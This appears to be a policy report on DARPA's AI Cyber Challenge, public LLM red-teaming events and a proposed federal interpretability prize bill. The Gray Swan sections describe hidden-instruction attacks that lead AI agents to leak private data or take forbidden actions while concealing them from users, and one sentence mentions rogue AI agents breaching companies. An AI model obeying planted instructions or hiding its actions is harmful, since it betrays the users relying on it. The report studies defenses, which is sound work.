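Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. In the semifinal, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. Better language models may account for much of the improvement, and the tasks and rules also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the teams' own engineering improved.

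Every team's system also found at least one flaw that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these flaws in August 2025, along with 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched, in ten projects.

| Team | Score | Prize in the final | Spending in the final | Patches counted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million | $103,300 | 37 | 84% |
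| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million | $39,600 | 24 | 79% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million | $31,800 | 63 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | – | $75,400 | 60 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | – | $57,800 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | – | $39,800 | 4 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | – | $7,800 | 3 | 33% |

DARPA advertised an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including a correct verdict on a warning. That makes it misleading to compare the figure, as DARPA did, with bug bounties, which companies pay people for reporting flaws and which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The presentation puts total spending at $359,000, of which only $82,000 was spent on language models.

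At an average of $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, but the counts in Zhang and colleagues' paper come to only about 430 correct submissions after removing duplicates. DARPA probably counted the duplicates, because Lacrosse's system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Without duplicates, the average is about $830 per success.

The cost of a fix is a more useful figure for a maintainer. The seven teams together spent about $8,300 per planted flaw that at least one of them patched, but they often worked on the same flaws. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 per accepted patch. That is cheap compared with a security engineer's time, but it excludes the two years the team spent building the system.

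### Reliability decided most of the ranking

Team Atlanta won mainly because its system kept running. One task used Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic, and the compiled test versions took up about a terabyte of disk space. Trail of Bits and Theori had been competitive, but their scores flattened around that point, probably because their systems ran out of space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug was second only to Team Atlanta at proving flaws, but it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code.

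Team Atlanta's winning system had problems too, silently failing on every task from one Java project. In a post after the final, the team recalled feeling more relief than excitement, because such a long unattended run had "demanded extreme engineering reliability".

Zhang and colleagues tried simple tools on the tasks under laboratory conditions to find out how hard the tasks were. Plain fuzzing, with no language model, found 34 of the 63 flaws. Two basic patching agents, given a crashing input for every flaw, correctly fixed 31 and 33 flaws respectively. The researchers concluded that a system applying such standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

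This finding is more credible because it is unflattering to teams that several of the authors belonged to. It also means the scores are poor evidence of whose methods were best, because a low score could reflect a weak method, a full disk or a bad strategy, and the organizers hadn't collected enough data to tell these apart.

Language models helped find harder flaws. Six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, mostly in tasks where the system was shown a proposed change and so knew roughly where to look. The models were also good at producing inputs in complicated formats, such as valid spreadsheets, which random variation almost never produces.

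### What the scoring distorted

Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points. It finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits and won $1.5 million less. The rules were still lenient, since Theori lost only 7% of its points even though the organizers rejected about two-thirds of its patches, many of them in bursts on one or two tasks. False reports can do far more harm to software maintainers than they did to teams in the contest. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, shut down its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

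Bundles also distorted the ranking. They brought Team Atlanta 136 points, about a third of its total, but hardly tested a separate skill, because a system that writes a patch for a particular crash has already matched the two. Of 99 bundles, only one paired the wrong items, and seven others failed because the patch was bad. In effect, DARPA gave teams extra points for flaws they had already proved and fixed, which widened the winner's lead.

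Judging warnings earned too few points to affect a team's plans. The organizers sent out 13 warnings, five of them false. Systems that relied on crashes could confirm a true warning but couldn't refute a false one, since failing to crash a program doesn't prove it is safe. Team Atlanta's system marked two of the false warnings as true. Maintainers see false alarms all the time, so judging warnings probably deserved more points.

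### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Automatic checks can confirm that a program no longer crashes, but not always that it still does what its users want. Experts read the patches from Zhang and colleagues' two basic agents and found that 38% and 46% of those that had passed the automatic checks were wrong. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors along edges. Others set an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself, which hid the bug without fixing it.

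The leading contest systems did better. Zhang and colleagues judged 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' patches to be wrong. Highly accurate systems typically tested each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the program again after patching it, or had a language model criticize the patch. Shellphish had no patches rejected, but it filtered its patches strictly and submitted only 11.

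DARPA partly anticipated that the contest would otherwise reward systems for stopping crashes without fixing the underlying flaws. It replayed every team's crashing inputs, which caught patches that blocked one route to a flaw but left others open. It also reserved the right to have people review patches after the round.

### Published code and slow adoption

Four teams released their systems on the day of the results, and the other three released theirs later. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outsiders still couldn't use them by March 2026, because the organizers had shut down the cloud setup that the systems were built for. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and couldn't work on a new project without that setup. Each team had also built its own version of the same basic services, so nobody could easily combine one team's bug finder with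 another's patcher.

Chin and colleagues, most of whom work at Georgia Tech, were introducing a replacement, so they had a reason to stress the difficulties. Their own comparison shows that three other teams had published standalone versions and a fourth had written a guide to running its system locally. They also showed that the problem was fixable by moving three of Team Atlanta's bug finders to a common framework that runs on a single machine, which took between one and about four days of work for each. With a budget of $50 for language models and 24 hours per project, the bug finders found ten new flaws in eight open-source projects. When the paper came out, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed another, and not yet responded about the other six.

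In April 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, accepted the framework as an early-stage project (Georgia Tech, 2026). Acceptance brings mentoring and contact with maintainers, and could help keep the code maintained after the doctoral students who wrote it move on.

DARPA and ARPA-H had set aside another $1.4 million for teams that applied their technology to software important to critical infrastructure. By the time this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reported. That averages $10,000 per flaw. The unspent $570,000 suggests that getting a tool into regular use was harder than the sponsors expected. The flaws found don't show that any of those projects now runs the teams' systems routinely.

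### General coding agents in 2026

Ordinary coding agents soon became about as good at patching as the specialized systems. In February 2026, members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, tested ten combinations of commercial agents and models on the final's 63 planted flaws, with no special instructions (*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). The best combination correctly fixed about 45, compared with 33 for a 2025 agent in the same test and 43 for all seven finalists combined.

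The comparison with the finalists favors the new agents, which received a crashing input for every flaw. In the contest, the finalists had to find the flaws first while managing dozens of tasks and a budget. The comparison with the 2025 agent is fairer and shows a large improvement in less than a year. The choice of model affected the results more than the software around it did.

About 20% of the best agent's passing patches were still wrong, a similar share to that of the two leading contest systems. The researchers reduced the problem by having a model choose among patches from several agents, which usually did better than any single agent. Team Atlanta used a more complex version of this approach in the contest, so some of its engineering remains useful with stronger models.

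In November 2026, OpenAI far exceeded the contest's scale. In one run on Linux, its automated system confirmed 948 flaws that could let an ordinary user take control of a machine, and drafted a patch for each. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of using the model at $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per flaw. That is well below Team Atlanta's $3,300, although the figures cover different software and expenses.

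The companies would probably have reached this point without DARPA, since they had the models and a strong commercial interest in coding. But the contest let outsiders compare seven methods on the same tasks, which a company's announcement rarely does. The software flaws from the contest are still useful as a test. *Prism* (2026), for instance, describes a repair system that fixed 77 of 92 flaws taken from AIxCC. Universities could also inspect, change and build on the published systems.

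### Why the format worked where it did

The format worked best at finding flaws, because a crash is easy to check and hard to dispute. The organizers could judge seven systems on 48 tasks in under a week without relying on anyone's opinion. Automatic checks could reject most failed patches but still needed human review, and the results were least trustworthy where automatic checking was weakest.

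Early funding kept a wider range of teams in the contest, including Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest, which finished fourth. DARPA would have learned much less about different approaches if only well-funded teams had reached the final. The donated credits also helped, but they gave teams little reason to try open models. Only one finalist used a model it had customized itself, and about 94% of spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

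The two-year schedule gave DARPA time to correct its rules. In the semifinal, a patch counted only if the same team had proved that the flaw existed, which put systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them at a disadvantage. DARPA dropped that requirement for the final. It then held three unscored rounds between April and June 2025 so that teams and organizers could find faults in their systems before prize money was at stake. Several systems still broke down, and without those rounds the final might have measured little more than which systems could keep running.

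DARPA planned for adoption too late. It required teams to publish their code but let them build it around a temporary cloud setup. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests include a category for systems that run cheaply on one machine, and that organizers work with maintainers from the start to plan how the systems will be put into real use. These changes would have cost little compared with the $29.5 million in prizes, and maintainers might have had working tools in 2025 instead of waiting for a university laboratory to rebuild them.

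## Public red-teaming events and the federal hackathon plan

Participants in public red-teaming events have between an hour and a few weeks to attack existing models, usually by typing prompts, whereas teams in the AI Cyber Challenge spent two years building systems. The hackathon that the AI Action Plan recommended in 2025 would be a red-teaming event of this kind, with academics looking for flaws in AI systems.

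Governments had already backed several such events. The White House supported one at the DEF CON hacker conference, the Pentagon held one on medical uses of language models, and British and American government institutes worked on two contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company.

| Event | Participants | Models | Tasks | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 | 8 | 21 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 |
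| Pentagon medical pilot, announced January 2025 | More than 200 | 3 | 2 medical uses | Not given | More than 800 possible flaws |
| Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | 44 | 1.8 million | 62,000 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 13 | 41 | 271,588 | 8,648 |

The successes aren't comparable across rows. At DEF CON, a success could be a model giving the wrong sum. In the Gray Swan contests, it was an agent doing something clearly forbidden or harmful, such as disclosing another patient's medical records.

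### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

The White House announced the Generative Red Team challenge in May 2023, when President Biden and Vice President Harris met with leading AI companies. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organized the event with two smaller groups, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Alan Mislove of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the office helped design the event around its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. NSF's computing directorate also supported the event, according to the organizers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), which doesn't give an amount.

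Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to try to make anonymized models fail in specified ways, such as revealing a hidden credit card number, getting arithmetic wrong or describing a mountain range that doesn't exist. When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. The slides give the rate as 45.39%, which doesn't match their counts. The top three participants each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

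Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported a 15.5% success rate, which is the 2,702 successes divided by all conversations. This average depends mostly on which tasks people chose, so it is a better description of the event than of any model. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, while a task about inconsistent treatment of minority groups drew 191. The models also differed, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete products with extra filters.

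Judges also disagreed about what counted as a failure. One task was to get a model to rate one group of people as less valuable than another, and a participant got a model to rate doctors above other professions. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, some judges thought the model was only describing the profession's value to society. Another judge, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, thought it had ranked people. Nobody has a test for this kind of failure as clear as the one in the AI Cyber Challenge, where a program either crashed or didn't.

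While analysts were still working through the data, Mislove wrote that the event had shown outside red-teaming to be an effective way to identify novel risks. AI Village, one of the organizers, later wrote in *Generative Red Team 3*, its announcement of a later event, that the 2023 contest did not uncover unknown flaws or show how to improve the models. AI Village's account is more believable because it came from an organizer and after the analysis. It is also what one would expect from the rules, since each task specified the failure in advance. Participants could find new examples of a known problem but were unlikely to find a new one.

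The most successful prompts at the event were hard to distinguish from ordinary requests, according to the organizers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). A filter strict enough to stop them would therefore also block many harmless users. The organizers add that people who volunteer their opinions and personal details, as they naturally do in conversation, may unintentionally push a model toward the answer they want.

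Outsiders can't reproduce most of the failures because the organizers put the conversations on GitHub as a "semi-public" dataset without labels showing which company's model had produced each reply. A researcher who finds a bad answer can't run the same prompt on the same model to see how often it fails. Getting the companies to participate had required White House involvement, and AI Village's founder, Sven Cattell, told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like". The organizers also gave the data to the companies to help them improve their models, but AI Village concedes that the findings from this event and its 2024 successor came in formats that vendors found hard to use at scale.

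The 2024 event tried to fix the problem with novelty. Participants looked for places where a model's behavior didn't match its model card, a document that describes what the model is for and how well it performs. One of the winners explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that AI Village wanted major flaws this time instead of one-off tricks. AI Village reports that participants found new failures and that some of the evaluations behind the model card were faulty.

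Flaws in language models are awkward to report, however. *To Err is AI* (2024), a case study of that event, points out that "vulnerability" isn't always a useful concept for systems whose outputs vary by chance. If a model gives bad advice once in a thousand conversations, a single transcript of it is accurate but nearly useless. The developer also needs to know how often the model gives that advice, and measuring this requires many more conversations.

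### The Pentagon's medical pilot

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) recruited people with healthcare expertise for its pilot, which Humane Intelligence conducted with the military's health agencies. The more than 200 participants included clinicians and healthcare analysts. They tested three popular language models on summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. An earlier CDAO exercise, in spring 2024, paid bounties.

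Participants wrote prompts about fictional patients, which protected real records, and the organizers masked the models' names to reduce bias. The exercise produced more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to the Pentagon's release (reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*). That is about four per participant. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases related to demographics, but gave few other details (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*, 2025).

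The 800 findings are only potential problems, best understood as suggestions for controlled experiments. Suppose a model leaves an important symptom out of its summary for 3% of male patients and 9% of female patients. That would be a serious bias, but a doctor who tries one patient of each sex will get two complete summaries 88% of the time (0.97 × 0.91) and miss it. A doctor who does see a symptom missing from a woman's summary can't tell whether her sex had anything to do with it. Finding out requires running the same notes through the model hundreds of times, changing only the patient's sex.

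CDAO seems to have understood this, because it planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors, a sensible use of a short exercise. A hospital system that buys models doesn't have to repair them if it can tell good ones from bad ones. Clinicians are also much better placed than AI researchers to know which omissions would hurt a patient.

The public can't judge the results, though, because the models' names are masked and the findings aren't described. Outsiders can't tell whether the flaws were new, repeat the tests or check whether a vendor fixed anything. The January 2025 announcement included no commitment to publish the datasets. CDAO was also writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own exercises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the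 office to go further, with red-teaming before deployment and a permanent repository of benchmarks. That would address the pilot's main weakness, which is that its value depends almost entirely on what CDAO does afterwards.

### A month of attacks on AI agents

Gray Swan's contest ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, and targeted AI agents, which can take actions as well as talk. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor and judge, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies also contributed money. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, played a small part because it joined as a co-judge on April 2, four days before the contest ended (Gray Swan, 2025).

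Participants worked online with anonymized agents that had simulated tools, such as access to a fake patient database. They tried to make the agents leak private data, abandon their safety rules, give out prohibited content or take forbidden actions. The organizers released new scenarios each week for four weeks. Automated judges quickly decided whether an attack had worked, and experts at the UK institute reviewed appeals. The organizers divided a $171,800 prize pool among 161 people, fewer than one in ten participants. The highest earner in the top ten received about $9,300.

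Participants broke all 22 models, on every type of behavior the contest targeted. Gray Swan (2025) reported success rates per chat from 1.47% for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, et al., 2025) instead counts successes per user session, which gives an overall rate of 12.7%. Both measures are valid, but rates from different contests can be compared only if they count the same thing.

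In the paper's more important comparison, participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material the agent was reading, such as a log file, compared with 5.7% when they attacked in the chat itself. This is a problem for the email assistants and web agents that companies want to sell, because those products have to read text that strangers wrote.

These results could be reproduced. The researchers made a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks and ran it against 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. Most of the models broke their rules on nearly every behavior within 10 to 100 tries. The researchers planned to keep part of the benchmark private so that developers couldn't train on it and criminals couldn't copy it.

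### The second contest and what it added

A three-week contest in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes, focused on hidden instructions. It made the task harder by requiring an attack to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. For example, an assistant asked to check for urgent mail might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user would have no reason to look further.

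In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored how well the reply concealed it. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report success rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even the lower rate is a problem for a product with many users. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 8.5%, an attacker has an even chance after 8 attempts. At 0.5%, it takes 139, which someone could send by automated email in a few minutes. An expert would probably need fewer, since the averages count attempts by experts and beginners equally. But contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a stranger sending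 email, who would have neither advantage, might need more.

Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, although many of the later successes were probably variations on earlier ones. If the models had only had a few weaknesses, the rate should have dropped as participants used them up, especially since the organizers removed exact duplicates.

Researchers had described hidden instructions by 2023, so this kind of attack wasn't new. The new findings came from comparing so many models under the same conditions. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A tester with limited time should therefore collect attacks on the hardest target. The sample included only 44 attacks on Opus, so the exact percentages are uncertain.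 Dziemian and colleagues also found no statistically significant link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. With 13 models they could have missed a moderate link, but buyers can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

When the researchers reran attacks on the models they had originally beaten, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attack that works only half the time is still useful to an attacker, who can try it again when it fails.

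There is less evidence that the contests led to fixes. The sponsoring companies received data on their own models, and 16% of the saved attacks worked on Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison favors the newer model because the saved attacks included some that contestants had written specifically for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while nobody had yet had a chance to write any for Gemini 3 Pro. Google may also have made the improvement for reasons unrelated to the contests.

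The competition data has been used more than the DEF CON conversations. CAISI helped design the analysis and was to receive the data. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI writes that it will use the data to improve its own security measurements. Gray Swan has also held further rounds of the contest, in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection's report on its model. Reflection cites the contest among its security tests.

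### What short events do well, and what they leave out

Public red-teaming events reach people whom a company would never think to hire. At DEF CON, a doctoral student from Germany found that models stated falsehoods more confidently in German than in English. The leader of an arts group in Tulsa asked a model about an early Oklahoma politician and got a flattering answer that omitted his role in passing racist laws. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop, "One thing you just can’t do internally is red team at scale."

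Attendance can overstate the effort involved, however. If each of the 2,244 people at DEF CON used a single 50-minute session, they spent about 1,900 hours in total, roughly what one employee works in a year. Their advantage was their variety. The Gray Swan contests gave people weeks, and a few skilled attackers had a disproportionate effect on the results. In the late-2025 contest, for instance, four of the five most widely effective families of attack each came from a single person.

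That makes these events good for recruitment. An institute that wants to hire attackers can watch thousands of them work before interviewing anyone, and the top ten in Gray Swan's spring contest won fast-tracked interviews at the company and the UK institute. DEF CON's organizers reached people earlier by bringing 220 students, many of whom might otherwise never have tried this work.

The attack data is cheap, too. The spring contest paid less than $3 in prizes for each successful attack, and the late-2025 one paid less than $5. (This ignores the cost of staff, judging and running the models, and many of the attacks resemble one another.)

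The contests don't explain why attacks work. Transcripts show only inputs and outputs, and participants couldn't see the model's internals. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that some attacks work on many models because of a shared weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions. CAISI cautiously repeats this reasonable guess, but the contest didn't test it. Testing it would require the kind of causal experiment that AI Forge calls for.

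The contests could supply material for that research. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models they tested. Anyone with enough computing power can run these attacks and examine Qwen's internals as they succeed. The attacks that beat the strongest models would be more interesting, but the organizers have a good reason not to publish them.

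The other gap is the lack of lasting defenses. A model trained to refuse one contest's attacks can still fail against new ones, as an adversarially trained image model can. CAISI responds that this is why the events are needed, since fixed tests go out of date as attackers adapt, while human contestants adapt too. Gray Swan repeats its contest for the same reason, and the repeated rounds measure weaknesses better than any single event could, but measuring a weakness six times doesn't remove it. Dziemian and colleagues accept this and call for protection outside the model, such as limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes decisions.

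AI Village instead changed what participants attack. It designed its third event around the evaluations that developers use to show that a model works, with bounties for errors and omissions in them. A corrected evaluation remains useful after a particular model is no longer in use, and a vendor can run it automatically, which was impossible with transcripts. This is the most promising of the replies, but AI Village's announcement predates the event, so it gives no results.

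The companies whose models are under attack help pay for the Gray Swan contests, which raises a question about the contests' independence. In spring 2025, Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at the laboratories' request, although a buyer would want to know them. The late-2025 results identified every model, including some with results that were embarrassing for sponsors, so company funding evidently allows some disclosure. A government sponsor with its own money could require it.

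### What became of the federal hackathon

By early December 2026, no federal agency appeared to have held the hackathon that the AI Action Plan proposed to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security. When the plan came out, Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* compared the idea to Hack the Pentagon, a program from the last year of the Obama administration that invited outsiders to attack the department's systems.

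GovCIO's *One Year Later*, a review of the plan's first year, covers a large research initiative, an export program and two platforms that give government staff access to AI models, but doesn't mention a hackathon for testing models. A trade publication's list of highlights could easily omit a small event, and a classified one wouldn't appear. Still, the plan was for the best people in US academia to take part, and recruiting them in secret would be hard.

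The federal hackathons that did take place in 2026 were for building software. CDAO and the Pentagon's research office joined the Navy for one in San Diego from June 16 to 19, where military personnel and technology companies were to "build working software for mission-critical challenges". The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, scheduled a virtual hackathon for September to November. GSA's *Super intelligence* page lists the event's subjects as AI agents and servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside data and tools.

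Neither should count as progress on the plan's recommendation. Someone who builds an agent in four days will notice if it doesn't work, but has little time to find out what a hostile document could make it do. Gray Swan's contestants attacked agents connected to outside data, like these, so an agency could combine the two kinds of event by paying a second group to break the finished projects.

CAISI's work on the late-2025 Gray Swan contest is the closest match to the initiative the White House described, but it doesn't fulfill that plan. The contest took place after the plan came out, involved a federal agency the plan had named and tested models for security vulnerabilities. But a private company hosted it, the UK institute and AI companies sponsored it, and it was open to the public instead of being built around American universities. It also didn't cover transparency. The government contributed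 expertise and received the data, which is a good deal for a center with a small budget.

The hackathon was more likely delayed because nobody was in charge of it than because it lacked money or willing companies. The plan put DARPA in charge of what became AI Forge, but it left the hackathon to a group of departments and academic partners. The maximum award for one AI Forge project is more than eight times the total prize money in Gray Swan's spring contest, and agencies can offer as much as Gray Swan did under the general prize law without approval from the agency's head. Companies are also more willing to take part than they were in 2023.

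Events may also have changed the government's priorities. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Such tests measure how much damage a model could do as an attacker, whereas the hackathon would have measured how easily someone could attack the model.

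### Hackathons inside a funded program

DARPA also uses the format in CLARA, a program to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, which draws conclusions from explicit rules in steps that a person can check. DARPA wants systems that can handle messy data, as machine learning does, and are easy to verify, as automated reasoning is. Machine learning alone is hard to explain, and automated reasoning alone struggles with large or untidy problems. DARPA's example applications include military planning, supply chains and treating patients with several conditions at once.

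Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes awards of up to $2 million per project, for a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. Some teams develop AI methods, others build a software library so that the methods work together, and competitive hackathons test whether they do. DARPA pays teams as they reach milestones, which include demonstrations, reports and taking part in program-wide events such as the hackathons.

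One team might have a model that predicts a patient's risk of kidney failure, and another a reasoning system that identifies dangerous drug combinations. Each works well in its own laboratory. At a hackathon, the teams would have a few days to connect them and recommend a treatment, with an explanation that covers every step. They might discover that the model outputs risk as a percentage while the reasoning system's rules require "high" or "low", and that the explanation omits the conversion between the two. It's better to find these problems in the first year than at the final demonstration, when there is no money left to fix them.

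This arrangement avoids several weaknesses of the public events. The participants are already on salary, so they don't have to risk a month's work on winning a prize. They know their systems' internals and can investigate why something failed. They also receive funding to fix it and may have to take the same test again. DARPA ties payment to participation, so a team that does badly can still be paid and has less reason to hide problems.

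CLARA's hackathons may draw a narrower range of testers than public events, because only funded teams are sure to attend. People who have spent a year on a method tend to test it in the ways they had in mind when they built it, while a nurse or an 11-year-old might try something else. At DEF CON, an 11-year-old got a model to give detailed directions to a volcano that doesn't exist, and he estimated that he had broken about seven models. CLARA's hackathons also mainly test whether the parts work together, so a system could pass them all without anyone having tried to attack it.

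Proposals were due on April 17, 2026, and DARPA aimed to complete its awards within 120 days of announcing the program. On that schedule, the first phase would have begun by late summer and would run until late 2027. DARPA could make the hackathons a stronger test at little cost by inviting a few outsiders to each one and paying them a small bounty for each explanation they show to be false.

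## Proposed federal prizes for interpretability, and the record of earlier prizes

A bill in Congress would create a prize for explaining how AI models work. Senators Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on December 3, 2025 as S. 3336, the U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025). The AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, paid people to find and fix software flaws, and the public red-teaming events paid them to make models misbehave.

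### Two competitions at Homeland Security

The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 270 days from enactment to start at least one prize competition on interpretability and at least one on adversarial robustness. Both would run under the general prize law, which the department can already use, so the bill's practical effect would be to require the competitions and authorize money for them.

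The interpretability competition must advance the science in a way relevant to "commercially available or widely used" AI products. The bill defines interpretability as how accurately people understand a model's decisions and how its outputs respond to changes in its inputs. The second half of that definition allows black-box methods such as RISE, which hides parts of an image and measures how the model's score changes, so a contestant might win without examining a model's weights.

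In the robustness competition, contestants would develop "capable" models that withstand attack in at least one high-risk use in government or industry. Homeland Security might choose cargo X-ray screening, for example, and ask for a model that smugglers can't fool by packing a box oddly.

The Secretary would write the judging rules after considering a few factors. For interpretability, these are how broadly a submission's principles apply, how useful it is in high-stakes settings, and how likely it is to create standards for government or industry. The robustness factors are similar but leave out standards. The factors are reasonable, but none specifies a measurement. To assess the one about standards, a judge would have to guess what a standards committee will adopt several years later.

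The department could divide each competition into phases and hire an outside organization to run it. It would have to consult the Commerce Department, NIST, NSF, the National Cyber Director and any industry experts it considers relevant. DARPA isn't on the list, although it ran the AI Cyber Challenge and has funded most of the research closest to the subject.

The Secretary would report to Congress within 180 days of the end of whichever competition finishes first, covering what the results mean for the two fields, what gaps remain and what Congress should do next. The report could therefore be due while the other competition is still running.

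### What $10 million would buy

The bill authorizes $10 million for fiscal years 2026 through 2030. That averages $2 million a year, or $1 million for each competition, before the department pays for judges, computing and staff. A single AI Forge project in the first cycle could cost up to $1.5 million.

The money might also arrive late. If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the 270 days would end on September 28, two days before the end of fiscal 2027, leaving only three of the five years. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, and the 270 days would run whether or not it did. It could still provide the full $10 million in the remaining three years, because the authorization covers the whole period.

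Small yearly installments would be awkward because the prize law requires the whole purse up front. With $1 million a year, Homeland Security could not announce a $4 million prize in the first year and expect later Congresses to cover the rest. It would have to run a series of small contests, wait several years to announce the large one, or persuade Congress to provide most of the money at the start.

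If Congress provided $5 million for the interpretability competition at once and the department spent $1 million running it, the department could pay five finalists $400,000 each halfway through and keep $2 million for the winners. With $400,000, a university group could hire a postdoctoral researcher and two or three students for a year. That is enough for serious work, but each finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge received five times as much.

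The sponsors are wrong to describe the $10 million as "some of the first significant federal funding" for basic research on AI security, as they do in *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan). DARPA's Explainable AI program alone had about $73 million over four years, and GARD and TrojAI were both well under way by 2020. The bill would, however, be unusual in requiring prizes for this research.

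### The bill and the federal record

Earlier programs suggest that the bill's wording is better for robustness than for interpretability. It lets the department add a red-teaming phase to the robustness competition, where attackers could design attacks for each contestant's defense, whereas GARD relied on published attacks. But the bill does not require the red-teaming phase, and a department short of money might drop it because good attackers also need paying. The prize would then probably go to a defense that somebody breaks within months.

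The goal of developing capable models is less realistic, because nobody will train a frontier model for a share of $5 million. Contestants could make an open model harder to attack, or build a small guard model that checks the inputs to a larger one, and the rules should suit work on that scale.

Homeland Security has little experience with research of this kind. The president requested $8.7 million for its core AI research in fiscal 2026, and the two competitions would increase that amount by almost a quarter in an average year. The bill allows the department to hire an experienced contest organizer, but the fee would come out of the same $10 million.

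The bill also doesn't require winners to publish, and the prize law gives the government no automatic rights to their work. A company could therefore collect the money and keep its method secret, and an interpretability method that outsiders can't test is of little use to the field. The department could prevent this with a rule like the AI Cyber Challenge's, which required finalists to release their code.

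### Where the bills stand

In May 2026, the page *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025) from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy service, listed no action on S. 3336 after its introduction. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, has since introduced a House version with the same two competitions and the same $10 million, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026), published on September 30. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports the House bill. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

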